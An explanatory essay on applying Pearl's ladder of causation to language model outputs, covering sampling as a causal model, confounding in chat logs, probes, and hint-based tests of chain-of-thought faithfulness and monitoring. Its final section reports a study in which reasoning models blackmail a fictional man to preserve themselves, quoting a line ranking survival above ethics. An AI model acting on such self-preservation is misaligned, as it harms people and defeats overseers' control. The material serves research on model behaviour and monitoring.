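# Pearl's ladder of causation applied to language model outputs

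## Three kinds of question about one model output

The ladder of causation is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's classification of causal questions into three rungs. An association question is about what goes with what in observed cases. An intervention question is about what happens if someone sets something from outside. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) pairs the rungs with seeing, doing and imagining, and gives medical examples: what we can learn about a disease from a symptom, whether taking aspirin will cure a headache, and whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache.

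Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, write text piece by piece and usually pick each piece partly by chance. The ladder applies to what they write much as it applies to headaches. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a small exchange as their illustration. A user asks a model, "What is your favorite color?", and the model answers that it is blue, the colour of the sea. Someone curious about that answer could ask:

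- In the exchanges on record, how often does "blue" go with a prompt like this one?
- If someone set the prompt to another wording, say "Which colour do you like best?", how often would "blue" come back?
- This time the user typed the original wording and got "blue". What would this same run have produced under the other wording?

In ordinary speech, people often use the same sentence to ask either of the last two questions. The intervention question is about the model's answers in general under the new wording, and anyone with access to the model can settle it by asking many times. The counterfactual question is about one run of the model that has already happened, and it includes the fact that the run produced "blue".

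All of these are questions that someone outside a model asks about it. Whether a language model can reason about causes is a separate subject. That was Pearl's main subject in 2018, when he argued that the learning machines of the day could not answer "what if" questions, and many researchers have since tested language models on imagined scenarios. In those tests, as Chatzi and colleagues note, people write the counterfactual statements. If there is a fact about what the colour run would have produced under another wording, it is a fact about a piece of software, and it would hold even if the model had no grasp of causation.

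### How a model writes

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers and punctuation marks. Its context is all the text it reads before producing the next token: the user's question, any hidden instructions from the operator, results from tools, and the part of the answer it has already written. The network processes the context using its weights, which are numbers learned in training, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by making each token's probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

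Before that step, the software divides the scores by a number called the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a temperature close to zero puts nearly all of the probability on the top token. If "blue" is twice as probable as "green" at temperature 1, it is four times as probable at temperature 0.5 and only about 1.4 times as probable at temperature 2. Many systems also discard improbable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability passes a threshold p.

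The sampler then uses random numbers to choose one token from what remains. The software appends that token to the context, and the cycle repeats until the sampler picks a special token that marks the end. A chance difference early in an answer can therefore change everything after it. Developers could remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but Chatzi and colleagues cite evidence from 2019 that models write worse that way.

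### The same process as a structural causal model

Pearl's theory requires a structural causal model, not just a list of probabilities. The model is a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and a noise term. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it as having four parts: background variables, which are determined outside the model; variables that the model explains; one function for each explained variable; and a probability distribution over the background variables.

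Chatzi and colleagues put token generation into this form. So, independently, did Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. In slightly simplified notation, step i of an answer looks like this:

```
D_i = f(S_{i-1})           probabilities from the context so far
T_i = g(D_i, U_i)          next token from probabilities and noise
S_i = S_{i-1} then T_i     the context grows by one token
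```

The prompt is S_0. The function f is the network with its weights, g is the sampler, and U_i is the noise (the random numbers the sampler uses at step i). Each U_i is independent of the others and of the prompt. Temperature can go into f, since it involves no chance. Top-k and top-p can go into either function without changing the output text. Chatzi and colleagues build them into the sampler, while Ravfogel and colleagues count any deterministic treatment of the scores as part of the network's computation.

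All the randomness is in the noise, U, so the weights, the prompt and U together determine every token of the answer.

An intervention, in Pearl's sense, replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged. Intervening on the prompt means replacing whatever normally supplies S_0 with a chosen text. Chatzi and colleagues also intervene in the middle of an answer, for instance by changing "blue" to "purple" and letting the model continue from there. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that one can also intervene on the weights, which changes f itself.

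To state the three questions exactly, let x be the wording the user typed and y the answer "blue". Let x* be the other wording and y* an answer to it.

P(y | x) is the probability of "blue" among observed exchanges with wording x. It answers the association question.

P(y | do(x)) is the probability of "blue" when someone sets the wording to x, regardless of who would have typed it unprompted. It answers the intervention question, and P(y | do(x*)) does the same for the other wording. P(y | do(x)) can differ from P(y | x). For example, if people mostly use wording x halfway through a chat about the sea, "blue" will appear often with that wording in the records, even if the wording itself doesn't make "blue" more likely.

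P(y* under x* | x, y) is the probability that the answer would have been y* had the wording been x*, given that the wording was x and the answer was y. Pearl gives the example of Joe, who has two years of college and a certain salary, and asks for the probability of some other salary had Joe finished his degree. The expression combines what happened to Joe, on the right of the bar, with a hypothetical case, on the left. Expressions on the lower rungs cannot combine two settings in this way. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, formally define the top rung as the one whose statements can join outcomes under several different interventions, such as "blue under x and green under x*". Pearl holds that evidence from a lower rung cannot answer a question on a higher one, and Bareinboim and colleagues proved this for almost all structural causal models.

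### Pearl's three steps

*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) gives a three-step procedure for computing the last of these expressions. The first step, abduction, updates the probabilities of the noise based on what happened. The second, action, replaces the equation for the variable being changed. The third, prediction, runs the altered equations forward with the updated noise.

A toy case with one token shows the arithmetic. Suppose the network gives these probabilities (the figures are invented):

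| | blue | green | purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| original wording, x | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| other wording, x* | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Suppose also that the sampler lays the probabilities end to end from 0 to 1, in the order of the table, then draws a single random number U and picks the token whose segment contains it.

The first step is abduction. Under x, values of U from 0 to 0.5 give "blue". The run produced "blue", so U was below 0.5, and nothing more is known about it. The second step, action, replaces x with x*. Values from 0 to 0.2 now give "blue", values from 0.2 to 0.7 give "green", and the rest give "purple". The third step is prediction. Under x*, two fifths of the values U may have had give "blue", three fifths give "green", and none give "purple". In the notation above, P(green under x* | x, blue) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, where 0.3 is the length of the interval on which U gives "blue"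 under x and "green" under x*.

The intervention question has different answers. If someone sets the wording to x* and runs the model again with fresh noise, the output is "blue" with probability 0.2, "green" with 0.5 and "purple" with 0.3. Knowing that this run produced "blue" raises the counterfactual probability of "blue" to 0.4 and lowers that of "purple" to 0. These counterfactual probabilities depend on the sampler, however. Another sampler with exactly the same token probabilities, such as the Gumbel-max sampler that both research groups chose, can use its noise differently and give different counterfactual probabilities.

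Now suppose someone had recorded the random number, and it was 0.41. We would no longer need abduction to infer U. Under x* the number 0.41 falls on "green", so this run would certainly have produced "green". The probability of three fifths in the earlier calculation reflected only our ignorance of U. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) illustrates the general point with a numerical example in which the observed facts leave only one possible value for the background variables, so the counterfactual is fully determined. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step and so recover the noise exactly, while Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text and infer what the noise may have been.

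An answer of many tokens needs the same treatment at every position, with each new token fed back into the context. In the illustration by Chatzi and colleagues, someone changes "blue" to "purple" in the answer. With fresh noise, the model might go on to thank the user for asking. With the original noise, the sentence about the sea turns into "It is the color of lavender", which keeps the shape of the original. (They made these sentences up to convey the idea; they are not measurements.)

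If a step is left out, the procedure answers questions on a lower rung. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) states that it answers association questions when there is no action, and intervention questions when there is an action but no abduction. This seems the clearest way to distinguish the rungs for a language model. Intervention and counterfactual questions both involve changing the prompt, but the random numbers are drawn again for an intervention question and kept the same for a counterfactual one.

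Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the updated noise as serving as "the random seed" in the prediction step. It stresses that the three steps *define* a counterfactual in a structural causal model. They do not estimate something that could be looked up elsewhere. So if the equations misdescribe how the software picks its tokens, the procedure will still return an answer, but about a different program.

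### The run as the unit

Pearl's aspirin question is about one person's headache on one occasion. Causal researchers call the subject of a counterfactual question the unit. Bareinboim and colleagues note that the background variables of a structural causal model, U, often represent units such as patients, students or customers. Any difference between patients that does not appear in the equations goes into U.

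The unit for a language model is a run, meaning one production of an output by fixed weights from one context with one draw of random numbers. The model itself is not the unit, because its weights are the same in every exchange, while the context and noise differ. Two runs from the same prompt are separate cases, like two patients with the same symptoms, and one may produce "blue" where the other produces "purple". The question "What would the model have said?" is therefore incomplete. It could mean the spread of answers under the other wording, or the answer this run would have given.

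*What is a counterfactual*, an introductory essay on LessWrong, makes the same point about a dice game. To say what would have happened after a different move, we have to know whether the replay uses the same roll or a new one.

Work on language models does not always draw the line there. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) pose a question at each of the three rungs about refusal, which is when a model declines to help with a harmful request. The first is whether certain activations (numbers computed inside the network while it processes a context) are associated with refusals. The second is whether replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses. The third is what change to the activations would have led to a refusal on one specific prompt that tricked the model into complying. They treat a prompt, its activations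 and its output as one case, and define the counterfactual output as the one the change would have produced with all other external factors held fixed. If the tokens are sampled, those factors must include the sampling noise. Otherwise the prompt does not identify a single case, because the model may refuse on one draw and comply on the next.

In the same paper, Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims, the top rung of the ladder, remain largely unverifiable for language models without controlled supervision. Yet two research groups compute counterfactual texts by the thousand. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Joshi and colleagues are mostly worried about claims about the inside of the network, such as the claim that some pattern of activations *is* the model's concept of honesty. Nobody has a settled list of variables for the inside of the network, let alone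 equations connecting them, but engineers wrote the equations for choosing tokens. Bareinboim and colleagues observe in a footnote that anyone who has the mechanisms themselves can read off any causal answer or get it by simulation. They had molecular biology and Newtonian physics in mind, but a sampler surely qualifies too.

Pearl thought that experiments cannot settle counterfactual questions because once patients have taken a drug, nobody can repeat the trial on those same patients with the drug withheld. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A language model run seems to be an exception, at least when someone has saved the random noise used in sampling and the machine repeats its arithmetic exactly.

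### When nothing is left to chance

At temperature zero, the software always takes the top token. The second equation becomes T_i = g(D_i), with no noise term U, so the model's answer is a fixed function of the context and P(y | do(x)) is either 0 or 1. Abduction has no noise to infer, so the intervention and counterfactual questions have the same answer. Running the model on the other wording therefore shows what this run would have produced with that wording.

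This holds when x is the whole context. If x is only one feature of it, the two questions remain distinct even at temperature zero. Suppose a researcher adds the word "please" to a thousand different requests and the refusal rate drops from 30 to 20 per cent. A hundred requests could have switched from refusal to compliance with none switching back, or two hundred could have switched to compliance and a hundred to refusal. The other words in each request make one case differ from the next, as noise did before. To find out how the word affected a particular request, the researcher has to run that request with and without it.

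## What records of past outputs can show

Running one request with and without "please" is a small experiment, but most evidence about chatbots in daily use comes from conversations that nobody arranged as experiments. Companies and researchers log what users type and what the model answers. In a usage study, they sort and count these entries, often using another language model to do the sorting. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) screened 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and risks of this sort were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones.

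These findings show associations in the conversations collected. They don't establish whether the topic itself changes how the model writes, because messages about a breakup differ from messages about a spreadsheet in many ways besides topic.

### An invented log of refusals

In a hypothetical log of 2,000 requests to a chatbot, half contain the words "I am a nurse". The model refused 10 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest. An operator who sees only these totals may well conclude that the sentence makes the model more compliant, and that typing it cuts anyone's risk of refusal by two thirds.

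Sorting the requests by what they ask for gives a different picture:

| | Routine questions refused | Risky questions refused | All refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a nurse" | 45 of 900 (5%) | 55 of 100 (55%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| No such words | 25 of 500 (5%) | 275 of 500 (55%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

For either kind of question, the refusal rate is the same with the sentence as without it. The totals differ because the self-described nurses mostly ask routine things:

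```
with the sentence:     0.9 × 5%  +  0.1 × 55%  =  4.5% +  5.5%  =  10%
without it:            0.5 × 5%  +  0.5 × 55%  =  2.5% + 27.5%  =  30%
```

The riskiness of the question is a confounder, meaning something that goes with the supposed cause and also affects the outcome. To remove its influence, an analyst can apply each group's refusal rates to one common mix of questions. The whole log is 70 per cent routine and 30 per cent risky, so the adjusted rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 55% = 20% with the sentence, and also 20% without it. In the notation of the ladder, with q for the type of question:

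```
P(refusal | do(sentence)) = sum over q of  P(refusal | sentence, q) × P(q)
```

This formula turns an association into an answer to an intervention question, but only if q captures everything that confounds the comparison. If the nurses' risky questions were milder than other people's, for example, we would expect the model to refuse them less often. The sentence itself could then be making the model more likely to refuse, even though both rates are 55 per cent.

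The raw 10 per cent is still the right figure for predicting how often the model will refuse the next batch of "I am a nurse" prompts from the same users, but it is wrong as a forecast of the refusal rate when other people start adding that sentence to their own questions.

The same calculation can be applied to real logs. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations and found sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) in 25 per cent of those about relationships, against 9 per cent overall. It gives pushback from users as a likely reason. Users pushed back in 21 per cent of relationship conversations and 15 per cent of others, and sycophancy appeared in 18 per cent of conversations with pushback and 9 per cent of those without. If those two sycophancy rates held for every topic, sycophancy would appear in 10.9 per cent of relationship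 conversations (0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9%) and 10.4 per cent of others. The extra pushback would then explain about half a point of a gap of some 16 points. This estimate is rough, because the published averages do not fit together exactly and pushback may matter far more in conversations about relationships than in others. The comparison is also affected by how sycophancy was measured, because the scoring software looked partly at whether Claude kept its position when challenged, and Claude cannot fail that test in a conversation without a challenge.

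### When observing a context equals setting it

An analyst who has all the text that a language model read faces no hidden confounders, because a user's job, mood and intentions can affect the answer only through that text. In medicine, adjustment for confounders is never quite complete, because a patient's state of health may influence both the choice of drug and the recovery, and no chart records all of it.

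The equations for token generation make this exact. Write h(x, U) for the answer that the network and sampler produce together from context x and noise U. Then:

```
P(y | x) = P( h(x, U) = y | S_0 = x )    the run started from context x
         = P( h(x, U) = y )              U is independent of S_0
         = P( y | do(x) )                the meaning of setting S_0 to x
```

Observing a full context therefore gives the same distribution of answers as setting it. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, accordingly treats the prompt as a root variable, one with no causes inside the model, and skips the second rung for prompts. He later argues that the third rung adds nothing either.

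In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) describes ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. All ten opened with the same request for an episode of a cartoon series and were answered by the same version of GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused nine times and complied once. If the ten contexts matched in full, these records estimate the refusal rate that anyone would get by submitting the prompt on purpose. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 56 per cent to nearly 100, and most long contexts occur in a log only once.

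That scarcity matters whenever the cause of interest is one feature of the prompt. The invented log could record every word of all 2,000 requests, which would remove hidden confounders, and for each request taken alone, observing the prompt would be equivalent to setting it. But the operator wants to know what *adding* the nurse sentence does to a request, and the log may not contain any request both with and without it.

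Hidden instructions leave a different kind of gap in the log, because the text that users type is then only part of the context. In another invented example, 80 per cent of the prompts with a certain wording come through a hospital's app, whose unrecorded instructions tell the model to answer clinical questions, and the model refuses 5 per cent of them. The other 20 per cent come through a public website, where it refuses 40 per cent. The log shows a refusal rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12 per cent, but someone who types the same words into the public website faces a rate of 40 per cent.

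The derivation also assumes a single h, meaning the same weights and sampler settings throughout, but many logs mix several. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of the values that Claude expresses, pooled conversations from four Claude models. Sharma and colleagues found that the risks they were tracking rose after May 2025, about when Anthropic released two new models, but they state that their data do not support attributing the rise to any version. Their caution looks right given WildChat, where the refusal rate of one fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 8.4 per cent in November 2023 to 25.4 per cent in March 2024. Once Kireyev accounted for the content of the prompts, adding the date barely helped to predict which ones the model refused, so the likelier explanation is that people had begun to ask for different things.

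Sometimes the model did not write the recorded answer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separated refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's filter. On one benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, the filter stopped 17.4 per cent of prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2 per cent. A log that combines the two measures the behaviour of the service rather than the model. If the filter uses only the recorded context and never changes, observing a context and setting it still give the same distribution of answers from the service as a whole. This would no longer hold if the filter also used the user's past behaviour.

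The way conversations enter a log can also make the derivation fail. The rising trend that Sharma and colleagues reported comes from conversations on which users chose to leave feedback. If users are more likely to leave feedback after a striking answer, runs whose noise happened to produce such an answer are overrepresented, and the second line of the derivation fails for the runs in the log.

### Chance refusals as a natural experiment

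Because sampling noise is unrelated to the user, a log contains something close to a randomized experiment. When two people send the same text to the same model and it refuses only one of them, the difference is due to chance. Kireyev uses this to study whether refusals drive users away. Here the model's output is the cause, and the outcome is whether the user writes again.

The data came from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from a demonstration site where visitors could try many models. A language model labelled each first reply as a refusal or not. With Koala-13b, one of the chatbots on the demonstration site, users were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. Much of that gap arose because users who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies. Kireyev adjusted for a risk score and for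 an embedding of the prompt, a list of about a thousand numbers that summarises its content. The gap shrank to 3 points, with a confidence interval from a 6.4-point decrease to a 0.2-point increase. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, a gap of 17 points remained after the adjustment.

Kireyev had enough data for 13 pairings of a model with a set of conversations, and seven of them showed a clear loss of between 3 and 17 points. At most, these figures show that refusals reduced continued use by that much among the conversations that the models refused, provided the embedding and the risk score capture everything else that influenced both the refusal and the user's decision to stay. But a phrase meant to trick the model could go undetected by the embedding, trigger a refusal and also be a sign of a persistent user. Kireyev calculated that, for six of the 13 pairings, such a hidden factor would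 have to more than triple the odds of a refusal between matched conversations to overturn the result. The demonstration site also let visitors change the temperature but didn't record the setting.

The method requires some chance variation in whether a model refuses. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 per cent of the risky prompts, and its refusals were so predictable that there were few fair comparisons. Kireyev therefore left it out of the main results.

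### Probes

When researchers have a model's weights, they can record its activations as well as its text. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from those activations, such as whether a prompt is harmful. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and bases its prediction on the sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that high accuracy shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model depends on it. Joshi and colleagues, who place probes on the first rung, explain that a property can be decodable without the model depending on it, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, much as the type of question did in the invented log.

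Devbunova (2026) reports a similar case in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell test questions from ordinary user requests, and took the probes' success as evidence that models recognise when they are being tested. But test questions usually come in a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and user requests do not. Devbunova trained a probe in the usual way on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrote ordinary requests in test format. The probe classified 98.8 per cent of the test questions and 94.5 per cent of the rewritten requests as tests. It missed every test question written in a conversational style. A second probe, trained on examples in which format and purpose varied independently, misclassified only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests and classified all the conversational test questions correctly.

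The second probe supports a better claim than the first, namely that the activations carry information that separates these test items from these requests even when their format does not. The claim still covers only the cases collected. All the conversational test items came from a single dataset, so the probe may have learned features specific to that dataset. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar weakness in probes for harmful prompts. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on familiar data, but when the researchers replaced the harmful content with something innocent and kept the phrasing ("How to make a bread"), the probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 per cent of the prompts as harmless.

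Even an association can depend on how the researcher words the examples. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) built 36 versions of a probe for whether a model recognizes a test, changing only the wording that presented a task as a test or as ordinary use. Across four models of different sizes, scores tended to rise with model size for 21 versions and to fall for the other 15.

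Even a complete record of past runs would not let a probe reach the second rung, because observing an activation, unlike observing a context, is different from setting it. The context fixes every activation, so an activation in the record changes only when the text changes, and the text also influences the output by other routes through the network.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared how heavily a truth probe weights parts of a model's activations with how much those parts affect the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and split its activations into thousands of components. Removing components that had large weights in the probe, but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, flipped 6 per cent of the answers. Removing random components flipped 1 per cent. Removing components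 that ranked high on both measures flipped between 13 and 27 per cent, depending on how many the researchers removed. They had to edit the activations to find out which components would change the answers, because the probe's weights alone did not show this.

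## What changed prompts and edited activations can show

Anyone who can run a model can make comparisons that are missing from its logs. Researchers send a question with and without one extra sentence, change a step in the model's written reasoning and let it continue, or overwrite activations inside the network. In each case they set something themselves and observe the output, so the experiments answer intervention questions. But many people use these experiments to make claims about particular answers ("the model said B because of the hint"), and such claims are harder to support.

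### Hints in exam questions

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out their working, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If the working mentions whatever influenced the answer, people can look for bad influences by reading it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same design on 12 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights the developers have published. The experiment goes like this:

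1. Put a question to the model without a hint and record the answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong options at random and put the question again with a hint that points to it, for instance a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. Count the hint as an influence if the answer has changed and now matches the hint.
4. In each such case, have another language model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

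Young took 498 questions from two standard tests, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science, and tried six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of the types add text, while the sixth only reorders the options. The five that add text moved the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models.

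Studies differ on how often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints. According to Young, the Anthropic study found a rate of 39 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's own figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8 per cent. On a similar test, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, got 59 per cent, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a looser criterion for acknowledgement may explain the gap from Anthropic's result. The criterion does matter, since the overall rate was 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7 when Young scored the same 10,276 cases by searching for keywords first and sending unclear ones to a panel of three models.

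The experiment contains two quantities. One is the effect of the hint on the answers:

```
P(hinted option | do(hint))  −  P(hinted option | do(no hint))
```

This is an average over the questions in the set, the randomly chosen targets and, if the model samples its tokens, the randomness of sampling. Every question appears in both versions, so the difference can't come from the questions themselves, whereas in the invented log of refusals it did.

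The acknowledgement rate, by contrast, is calculated only over the answers that the hint changed, so it requires deciding, for each answer, whether the model would have given it without the hint. This is a counterfactual question, which the experiment is designed to answer by comparing two runs.

### Switches that happen anyway

Sampling alone can change the answer from one run to the next, so a switch to the hinted option may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues correct for this by looking at switches to unhinted options. They assume that chance switches are spread evenly across the available options.

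Suppose 1,000 questions have four options each, and the first answer is never the hinted one. With the hint in place, the answer moves to the hinted option 200 times and to one of the two remaining options 60 times. The hint didn't point to those two, so the 60 switches look like chance, about 30 for each option. Presumably another 30 or so of the 200 switches to the hinted option were chance too, which leaves 170 that the hint caused. If the judge found an acknowledgement in 68 of the 200, the raw rate is 34 per cent and the corrected one is 68 / 170, or 40 per cent. (This takes it that none of the 68 was a chance switch.)

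Assuming that chance switches spread evenly across the options works poorly when the hint points to the correct one. A model that answered wrong the first time will often answer correctly on a second try even without a hint, so chance switches are more likely to be to the correct answer. Young avoided this problem by hinting only at wrong options, but ran each question without a hint just once per model and counted every switch to the hinted option as influence.

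Another remedy is to remove the randomness. Young set the temperature to zero. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) (CoT means chain of thought) applies the same rule to answers generated by always taking the most likely token, which is in effect the same setting. A switch then shows that the hint changed the answer to that question. But this works only if the same prompt always produces the same answer, and commercial services such as the one Young used don't guarantee that even at temperature zero.

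In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the sampling random. They use a third-rung definition, under which the hint caused an answer if the model gives it with the hint and would not have given it without. They then work out how much can be learned about such answers from many runs with the hint and many separate runs without it.

Say a model answers B in 50 of 100 hinted runs and in 20 of 100 unhinted ones. In their notation p1 = 0.5 and p0 = 0.2, and

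```
R = (p1 − p0) / p1 = (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6
```

The hint caused at least 30 of the 50 B answers, since at most 20 of them would have been B without it. The number is exactly 30 only if the hint never turns a run away from B. It might do so, perhaps because the model treats it as unreliable. If the hint changed the answer in all 20 runs that would otherwise have given B, then it caused all 50 of the B answers we see. Separate samples with and without the hint can't distinguish these cases, however many runs someone makes.

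This matters for the people who want to use chains of thought for monitoring. Suppose a monitor (another model that reads the working) reports the hint's influence in 35 of the 50 B answers. How many of the hint-caused answers did it catch? If there are 30 of them, it may have caught every one, with its other five reports falling on the remaining 20 answers. Or it may have flagged all of those 20 and only 15 of the 30. Fu and colleagues prove that in general, with T for the share of B answers that the monitor flags,

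```
(T + R − 1) / R   ≤   share of hint-caused answers caught   ≤   T / R
```

with the ends cut off at 0 and 1. Here T is 0.7, and the range runs from 50 to 100 per cent. The measure in common use reports only the upper end. The 40 per cent in the earlier example is an upper figure in the same sense, because it credits every acknowledgement to a switch that the hint caused.

Fu and colleagues also trained models to describe the role of hints in their working, and whether the training appeared to help sometimes depended on which bound they used. With one training method, a small Qwen model's score on logic questions, calculated from the same runs, rose by 12.45 points under the upper bound and fell by 6.22 points under the lower one.

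The choice of questions to average over can also make a result look better than it is. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that pass their activations through the same layers several times, divides by the same ratio R separately for each question and averages only over questions where the hint raised the success rate. This is understandable, since the ratio is meaningless when the hint's effect is zero or negative. But the average then leaves out any questions where the hint lowered the success rate, and with few runs per question it will include some where the rate rose by chance.

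### One hypothetical, many prompts

Suppose a paired-prompt experiment is meant to test whether a model would have given the same advice had the user been a woman. The equations for token generation contain no variable for the user's gender, only the text of the context, so someone has to choose a new text. There are many candidates, each with its own distribution of answers. They could change a name in the signature, add "I am a woman" at the start, or rewrite the whole message as the user might have written it had she been a woman.

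Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, asked the model Qwen3-8B whether to interview an applicant for a mid-level IT job. They kept the résumé the same and changed the name, using four names stereotypically associated with Black women, Black men, White women and White men. To choose the prompts, they first ran every prompt in an existing collection 100 times and kept eight for which the decision varied, with a yes in 46 per cent of runs on average. Changing the name changed which considerations appeared in the model's reasoning, and these shifts helped to explain the biases in its decisions.

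That is good evidence about names, but it is an incomplete answer to "had the applicant been a woman", because even this small design has two female names, and a name also suggests ethnicity and perhaps age or class. Stating the applicant's gender outright would avoid those associations, but applicants rarely do so, and the model might respond to the oddness of the sentence.

How much wording can matter is visible in Young's data. All the hints there fit one description, "the prompt pointed to a particular wrong option", and for any given question the option was the same. Yet models acknowledged the hint in 35.5 per cent of the cases where it claimed that the model had picked the option in an earlier conversation, and in 79.4 per cent where it said that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. For Qwen3.5-27B the rate was 24.2 per cent with the Stanford professor and 96.4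 per cent with a hint about the automated grading system. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since each hint moved a different set of answers.)

A researcher can try many wordings and report the spread, which is better than trusting one. Combining the results into a single number requires weights. Weighting by the messages that women actually send would bring back the problem with logs, because those messages may differ from men's in topic and length as well as in any mention of gender. I doubt any choice of weights is neutral. The practical course is to make the question answerable by naming the exact texts, replacing "had the user been a woman" with "had the signature read Emily instead of Greg".

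### Changing a step in the reasoning

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, suggests thinking of the chain of thought less as a model's account of its own reasoning and more as a scratchpad for memory and planning. The scratchpad is part of the context, so anyone running the model can edit it to test whether an answer depends on it.

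Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, give the example of a model that has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts by multiplying five digits by four, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. To measure how much one sentence of such working matters, they do the following:

1. Keep everything before the sentence, and let the model continue from there 100 times with fresh noise.
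2. Discard the continuations that open with a sentence of much the same meaning, going by a numerical measure of similarity.
3. Let the model continue another 100 times from just after the original sentence.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. If 80 per cent of continuations end in 19 and 20 per cent in 20 when the sentence stays, and the split is even when something else replaces it, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

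Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard maths problems, using one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each, with an average length of 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, had ranked calculations highest. The results probably differ because a model that is following a plan will usually do the calculation anyway, so replacing that sentence changes little if the model can keep writing.

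They call their measure "counterfactual importance", but it compares two interventions:

```
P(answer | do(earlier text + a different sentence))
P(answer | do(earlier text + the original sentence))
```

The first is an average over the different sentences the model might have written at that point, and both are averages over all the noise that follows. Discarding the similar continuations does no harm here, because the noise that picks a sentence is independent of the noise that comes after it. The question is very specific because the earlier text comes from one particular run, but the rest of that run's noise is gone, so even continuations that keep the original sentence can end in different answers. *Project Ariadne* (2026) likewise changes one step of an AI agent's reasoning and resamples the later steps, though it writes the result in counterfactual notation. Learning how the original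 run would have ended with the change would require keeping that run's noise.

*Thought Branches* applies the method to a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man named Kyle over an affair, apparently to protect themselves. For each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. When they removed an idea, the model often brought it back a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared and counted the attempts.

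Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them hardly changed what the models did (a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Planning sentences had a larger effect. All types of sentence looked about equally important on the simpler measure, which lets the idea return.

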